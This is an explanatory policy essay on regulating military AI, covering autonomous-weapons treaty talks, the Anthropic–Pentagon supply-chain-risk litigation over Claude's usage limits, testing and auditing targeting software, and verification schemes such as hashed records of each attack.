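A bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. The United States and Russia were among the major military powers that opposed the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs the technology.

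The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The president has a point, because the experts' previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block the result, and the states that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 can also prevent a treaty in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty without them outside the convention, as governments did with landmines and cluster munitions, but it would not bind the countries that build the most advanced systems.

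### Agreements that cover more than weapons

The agreements that do cover headquarters software are voluntary. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its definition of military AI includes decision-support systems for defence leaders at all levels. Endorsing states commit to having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, testing systems for well-defined purposes, and training personnel to reduce automation bias. In the coastal campaign, these commitments would apply to the building scores, the campaign plans and probably the forecast for ministers. But no one checks whether states keep them, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration.

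Summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first call to action. China did not endorse the more detailed document from the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration. The United States and China, the two countries whose practice matters most, did not sign.

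The UN General Assembly, which can't impose binding rules on states, has also started to discuss military AI beyond weapons. In December 2024 it voted 159 to 2 for a resolution affirming that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asking for states' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. A resolution the following year arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. Klare reported that by then the United States had joined Russia in opposing UN resolutions on military AI.

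### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

An AI company can also restrict by contract how an armed force uses its models. The American company Anthropic tried this with Claude, its family of AI models. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, but it refused.

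Anthropic argued that fully autonomous weapons can't yet exercise the critical judgment of trained troops and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. It said the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on the weapons' reliability. The company also denied wanting a role in military operations. It said operational decisions belong to the military and described its two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use.

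The Pentagon mainly worried about depending on a supplier that could restrict the software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Michael also wrote that an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and denied having a remote "kill switch". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

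On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It relied on two different laws, so two courts have considered the dispute:

- In California, a federal judge blocked the government's actions in late March while the case continued, as Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports. On August 27 she set aside one designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim", and the judge found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
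- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports. The majority also held that the law did not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion and not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms.

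On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now the second designation stands, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its work.

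The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that its planning software could fail in the middle of a campaign. A contract could address much of that risk by guaranteeing access to a fixed version and notice of changes. NSPM-11 takes a firmer approach, barring vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval and requiring officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy.

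The Pentagon can waive or rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own, but it needs the company's agreement to change a contractual limit. That is an advantage of contracts, but voters did not choose the company, it may not see how officers use its model on classified networks, and the Pentagon can switch to a competitor that sets fewer conditions.

Anthropic's two limits would not have restricted most uses of AI at a headquarters, even if the Pentagon had accepted both. They covered fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, so they would not have applied to a list of foreign targets that people approve. Claude's use with Maven during the war with Iran fell outside both limits. The dispute was therefore more about who may limit military AI than about how a headquarters should check it.

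### Is existing law enough?

The rules differ in what they cover and how firmly they bind:

| Rule | Autonomous weapons | Headquarters software | Decision to go to war | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Only as part of a weapon system | No | Binding within the Pentagon, with waivers |
| British AI directive | Yes | Yes | No specific rule | Binding within the ministry |
| NATO principles | Yes | Yes | No specific rule | Political commitment |
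| Draft UN text | Yes | Not if a person approves each attack | No | Not adopted |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Yes | Partly, through advice to senior leaders | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's two limits | Only fully autonomous ones | No | No | Rejected by the Pentagon |
| Existing international law | Yes | Yes, through the people who use it | Yes | Binding |

The case for relying on existing law is that it applies to what people do, whatever tools they use. The duty of precaution, for example, covers staff who plan an attack at a headquarters. A general who approves a school as a target still has that duty even if software nominated the school. Additional Protocol I also requires its parties to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare, and some targeting software arguably counts as a means or method. New rules written for today's software could be out of date before enough states ratified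 them.

Critics reply that the law was not written for automated targeting decisions and leaves too much open. For example, it requires commanders to do what is "feasible" to verify a target, but a headquarters that has decided to strike 1,000 targets in a day could claim that only half an hour per target was feasible, even though it set that pace itself. Lawyers also generally judge proportionality attack by attack, so each of the eight substation strikes could be lawful despite their combined effect. The UN Charter limits when a state may use force, but it doesn't require ministers to find out which parts of the case for war came from software.

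Russia and other defenders of existing law are right that it already applies above the tactical level, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover most headquarters software. But the critics are right that the law's broad duties don't specify how much checking by an officer is enough. A government that thinks existing law suffices could publish what it believes that law requires of software that proposes targets, including the evidence officers must see and the tests that must follow an update. The United States adopted its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 without waiting for a treaty, and it could do the same for the programs that choose what those weapons attack.

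## How can human control be verified?

A government that published requirements for targeting software would still have to check whether the software works as specified and whether officers exercise the control the rules require. A rival state may want proof of both. Good evidence on one point can leave the others unresolved. The software could pass every test while tired officers approve its proposals unread, and officers who study every proposal may have no way to prove it to the rival state.

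### Testing a weapon and testing a plan

The radar-hunting munition is fairly easy to test. Engineers can set up listed and unlisted radars on a range, fly the munition past them several hundred times and count its mistakes. Each trial has a right answer, and the munition works alone and does not change over time.

Testers have no right answers against which to score a program that drafts campaign plans, so they have to check narrower things. A program could do well on all of these checks and still recommend a campaign that fails. Testers can count how often its plans use tanker squadrons that aren't available, or see whether rewording an order changes how the program ranks plans. They can also ask experienced planners to grade plans without knowing who wrote them. If the graders disagree widely about the same plan, their grades mean little.

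The data also change. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI can perform much worse outside its training conditions, sometimes because of differences a person would consider irrelevant. A system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics. Repeated tuning can make this worse, because engineers fit the system to the place where they test it. Test results therefore become less reliable as wartime conditions diverge from test conditions, and an enemy will try to make them diverge faster.

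Updates cause a similar problem. If a supplier releases a new version every month and a full test takes six weeks, the headquarters will replace each version before its test is finished. It could keep an old version longer, or run a short test on a fixed set of files after each update. The short test would probably have caught the update that tripled the building program's errors. But a fixed set goes out of date, and a supplier that sees it too often may improve the program's score only on those files.

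Networks of programs are even harder to verify. Twelve connected programs form 66 pairs, and if each program receives a monthly update, the combination changes every two or three days on average. Errors can also arise when every program works as specified. For example, an image program might label a truck a launcher with 60 percent confidence, a second program might put the label on a map without the percentage, and a third might plan a strike as if the label were certain. To find this error, testers have to run the whole chain, including the people who use it, and trace individual facts from one end to the other.

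### What the Pentagon requires of its software

American rules for buying military software cover testing better than human oversight, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026). Lugo and Davis examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software, by taking two invented programmes through its planning phase. One would combine imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other, included for comparison, would use conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights. They then rated how well the rules guided a programme office on five concerns.

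For the targeting programme, the guidance on testing was rated "explicit", and the guidance on the other four concerns (data, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight) was rated "partial". The Pentagon has published principles on accountability and on people's ability to override AI. But the pathway does not require an oversight plan, or a specific review before development begins to confirm that people will be able to supervise the software. The ordinary rules were generally enough for the flight planner, because a person can check a route against known fuel and weather figures.

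Two of the other gaps also affect oversight. The rules don't clearly require a record linking each release to the data and model behind it. Investigators would need that record to explain why a school's score rose from 74 to 83. The rules also set no standard for how far a model's performance can decline before a programme must retrain it or seek approval again. Even the good rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance that a programme office has to know about and apply.

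These ratings are one analyst's judgments about documents. They show that an office could follow the pathway without planning for oversight, but not how many offices do so. A careful manager could plan for it without being told to.

### The Pentagon's testing office

Good rules also need testers who don't answer to the people buying the weapon. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to provide them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to drop redundant work and cut its staff, which he expected to save $300 million a year. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

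The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has since examined the effects. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026, but it starts from 89 posts instead of 126, so it may not count the same staff. The testing office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

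The remaining staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in saying so, but GAO also concluded that the office's capacity had fallen. The cuts matter most for weapons the Pentagon buys quickly. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

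Outsiders can also see less of what the testers find, because the testing office has removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). A legislator who wanted to know whether a new drone had passed realistic tests would now have to ask the Pentagon.

A different Pentagon office, which oversees the responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by then. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in summer 2025 about one AI use each. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes'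 *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases can't represent the whole department, but an office that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system probably isn't planning to measure how well people supervise it.

### Measuring how officers decide

A headquarters needs a log of officers' decisions to find out whether they really review what software proposes. An entry such as "approved, 02:13" proves only that someone pressed a button. A useful entry would also record the program's version, the evidence the officer opened, the time spent on it, and the reason for the decision.

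The time officers spend on each approval is the easiest thing to measure, but averages can mislead. If an officer spends six minutes on each of 80 files and 15 seconds on each of another 20, the average is almost five minutes. The headquarters should therefore look at the shortest reviews. Long reviews are weak evidence of careful examination, since an officer may leave a file open while answering the telephone. If commanders start judging staff by this measure, some officers will wait before approving a file just to lengthen the recorded time.

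The override rate is the share of proposals that officers reject. A rate of 2 percent could mean that the program makes few errors or that nobody is checking, so the headquarters needs to compare it with an independent estimate of the program's error rate. The update to the building program raised its error rate from 2 to 6 percent. If officers rejected 2 percent of proposals both before and after the update, they missed at least two-thirds of the errors after it. The headquarters could notice this without knowing which proposals were wrong.

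The headquarters can measure officers' attention more directly by planting target files that it knows to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many the officers reject. Airports test security staff the same way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures. If officers reject 40 of 50 planted files, their true detection rate is probably between about two-thirds and nine-tenths.

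The planted errors have to resemble real ones. For example, a file with a plausible label and an eight-year-old photograph tests whether officers check dates, but one that mislabels a large hospital as a barracks tests very little. The system also has to block a planted target automatically after someone approves it, so that the test doesn't lead to a strike on a real building.

### How many records must an auditor check?

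None of these measures shows whether a particular decision followed the rules. To find out, an auditor has to review individual records and compare the evidence available at the time with other sources. Nobody can do this for every approval in a large campaign, but a random sample may be enough.

Suppose 1 percent of approvals break the rules. The chance that a randomly chosen record is clean is 0.99, and the chance that *n* such records are all clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

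1 − 0.99ⁿ

If one approval in 100 breaks the rules, an auditor who checks 100 randomly chosen records has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one violation. Checking 299 records raises the chance to 95 percent. The size of the log hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 299 records are enough for 15,000 approvals or for 150,000. At half an hour per record, the audit would take about 19 eight-hour shifts. Rarer violations need much larger samples. If only one approval in 1,000 breaks the rules, the auditor needs 2,995 records for the same 95 percent chance.

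Finding no violations in a sample doesn't prove that there were none overall. If all 299 sampled records comply with the rules, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all approvals broke them. Among 15,000 approvals, that could still leave more than 100 violations.

The calculation also depends on the log being complete. If officers approve the most rushed strikes by telephone and nobody records them, the auditor will sample only the careful decisions. One remedy is to compare the log with something harder to leave out, such as the number of munitions that units fired. If they fired 520 and the log accounts for 500, the auditor should investigate the missing 20 first.

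The auditor must also be able to recognise a violation in the record. If only half of the violations are visible in the records, an auditor who checks 299 of them has a 78 percent chance of finding one, and needs to check 598 to get back to 95 percent. Some violations may leave no trace. An officer who looks at a photograph for two minutes while thinking about something else leaves the same entry as one who studies it. Audits are therefore much better at showing that officers skipped a required step than that they used their judgment. Seeded targets help test judgment, so a headquarters would want to use them alongside audits.

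### Why inspectors can't simply look

A rival government can't see these logs and has little reason to trust the auditors. In nuclear arms control, inspectors could visit a base and count missiles. A missile is large and takes a long time to build, so the count stays roughly right after the inspectors leave.

Counting drones reveals little about whether humans control them. The physicist Jürgen Altmann explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that the same drone could attack under remote control or by itself, and only the software would differ. Armed forces would almost certainly refuse to let foreign inspectors read that software. Even if inspectors read it and found nothing wrong, engineers could load a different version soon after the visit. A US commission on AI concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable".

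Some technical measures could make late software changes harder. *AI Verification*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests examining which parts of a machine its AI chips control, protecting approved code against tampering, and monitoring the radiation a computer gives off as it works. These measures would cover only the machines that inspectors have seen, and a state could keep others elsewhere. They would also give a rival a close look at the hardware.

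*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of past inspection systems, found that safeguards focused on declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s. Inspectors could have the same problem with autonomous drones, which are far easier to hide than a uranium plant.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose checking attacks afterwards instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. Their scheme assumes a treaty under which a person must select each target and order each attack, and an international organisation to enforce it. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a digital file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The scheme would work like this:

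1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the record's hash and the time of the command.
3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired. The command must have come first.
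4. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes but not the records.
5. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks at random, or because someone has raised doubts, and asks for the original records. It computes their hashes again and compares them with the stored ones.

This would detect whether a state had altered a record after a suspicious attack, or whether a registered weapon had fired without an earlier command. Altmann also lists signs that could justify a challenge, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

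The scheme would reveal little at first. Stolen hashes would be only "strings of gibberish", as Gubrud and Altmann argue, but the time stamps stored with them could show how many attacks a force makes and when. An opened record would reveal more, including how well the sensors perform and how the operators work. The delay before a record is opened reduces the harm, but a force may use the same sensors for twenty years.

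A state could evade the scheme in several ways. It could use unregistered weapons, which would leave no hashes to check. It could say that the enemy had destroyed the requested records, and in a war this would often be true. It could also feed false video into the recorder, because a hash proves only that nobody has changed a record since the device sealed it. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

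The scheme also can't distinguish good control from bad, because an operator who approves every attack without thinking would still produce a valid record. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid this by requiring commanders to have enough information without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could check what was on the screen, but not whether the operator thought about it.

The radar hunter could never comply, because no person orders its attack on a particular truck. For remotely controlled drones that are destroyed when they strike, Altmann suggests sending the data to the control station just before impact and sealing it there. A drone that lost its link would then have to break off its attack, so an enemy could protect its radars by jamming the link. A state that expects heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to refuse, even if it does not intend to cheat.

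Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, would therefore add site inspections and intelligence that each state gathers itself. They don't expect these to catch every violation, but they argue that the risk of discovery would outweigh an uncertain military gain. Their argument is plausible for large programmes, which need extensive testing that is hard to hide, but weaker for a few hundred drones whose software a small team could change during a war.

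States have often agreed to limit weapons without a way to verify compliance. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, which has no compliance measures. But an army loses little by giving up blinding lasers. If autonomous weapons turn out to decide battles, each side will worry much more about whether the other is cheating.

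### Measures that require less access

Rivals who would never exchange records of their attacks might still accept more modest measures:

| Measure | What it could detect | What it would reveal | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on visible features, such as weapon mounts | Forbidden equipment on a vehicle | The vehicle's design and numbers | Store the equipment and fit it in wartime |
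| Data exchanges and observers at exercises | Undeclared types, or tactics that seem too fast for human operators | Inventories and some tactics | Use remote control whenever observers are present |
| Hotlines | Nothing directly, though a caller can ask about an incident | What the caller has noticed and fears | Lie or fail to answer |
| Agreed conduct for uncrewed craft | A craft that comes too close or fails to withdraw | How the craft will react | Obey in peacetime and load other software for war |

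Limits on visible features would work best if states banned armed uncrewed vehicles altogether, because inspectors can see a bomb bay or a gun. Altmann thinks it is too late for that, since around 40 countries already have armed drones. A narrower rule could require every armed drone to carry an antenna. Inspectors would then notice drones without one, like the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, but a drone with an antenna can still attack by itself.

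Data exchanges have a precedent in Europe, where states agreed to give one another photographs of their main weapon types and details such as the weight of a tank and the calibre of its gun. Altmann proposes extending these exchanges to remotely controlled weapons. They help a rival notice a new type of drone but don't show who decides to fire.

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their naval ships would keep clear of one another and not simulate attacks. Similar rules for uncrewed boats could require them to keep a minimum distance, send a signal identifying themselves as uncrewed, and withdraw after a first exchange of fire. Each navy could use its own radar to check the other's compliance, without seeing any software.

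This makes agreed conduct the most practical of these measures for rivals who distrust each other. It doesn't verify human control, because a boat that keeps its distance could be following a person's commands or a program's. But if the aim is to prevent an accidental war, the boat's behaviour may matter more than whether a person controls it. The main drawback is that a predictable boat is easier to exploit. If a navy knows that the other side's boats always turn away at 500 metres, it can use its own boats to push them out of a shipping lane.

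### Headquarters software and nuclear command

Almost none of this would let one state verify another's headquarters software. Inspectors could compare a drone's attack with its record because other people may observe a missile launch. A rival could not see a program draft a plan or drop a building from a list. The records would also contain intelligence sources and future targets, which no state would hand over after a few months. The Alva Myrdal Centre found that verification depends most on how deep inspectors' access goes and on agreed triggers for inspections. With headquarters software, rivals would have little access and few events that could serve as triggers. States could still describe their procedures or software tests to each other, but a rival would have to take these descriptions on trust.

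Sealed records could be much more useful within a country. A headquarters could send the hash of every target file to an inspector general or a legislative committee on the day an officer approves it. The files would stay classified in the military's archive. If a missile later hit a school, investigators could confirm that nobody had changed the file after the strike. They would still need the legal power to open it, and the hash would not show whether the file had been accurate.

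Nuclear command is even less open to inspection. A foreign inspector who learned how an order travels from a president to a missile crew might also learn how to block it. Sampling wouldn't help, because there are no nuclear launches to sample. An auditor with the right clearance could examine how officers handled exercises and false alarms, but the findings would reassure only the auditor's own government. A rival therefore couldn't check whether Washington or Beijing is keeping the 2024 promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

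A state might provide limited evidence of human control by showing inspectors a mock-up of a launch centre in which two people have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach. This would show that the mock-up needs two people, but not that every real launch centre does. Inspectors would also learn nothing about the software used to warn those two people, or the president, that an attack is under way. Britain and Norway have worked on the related problem of confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.
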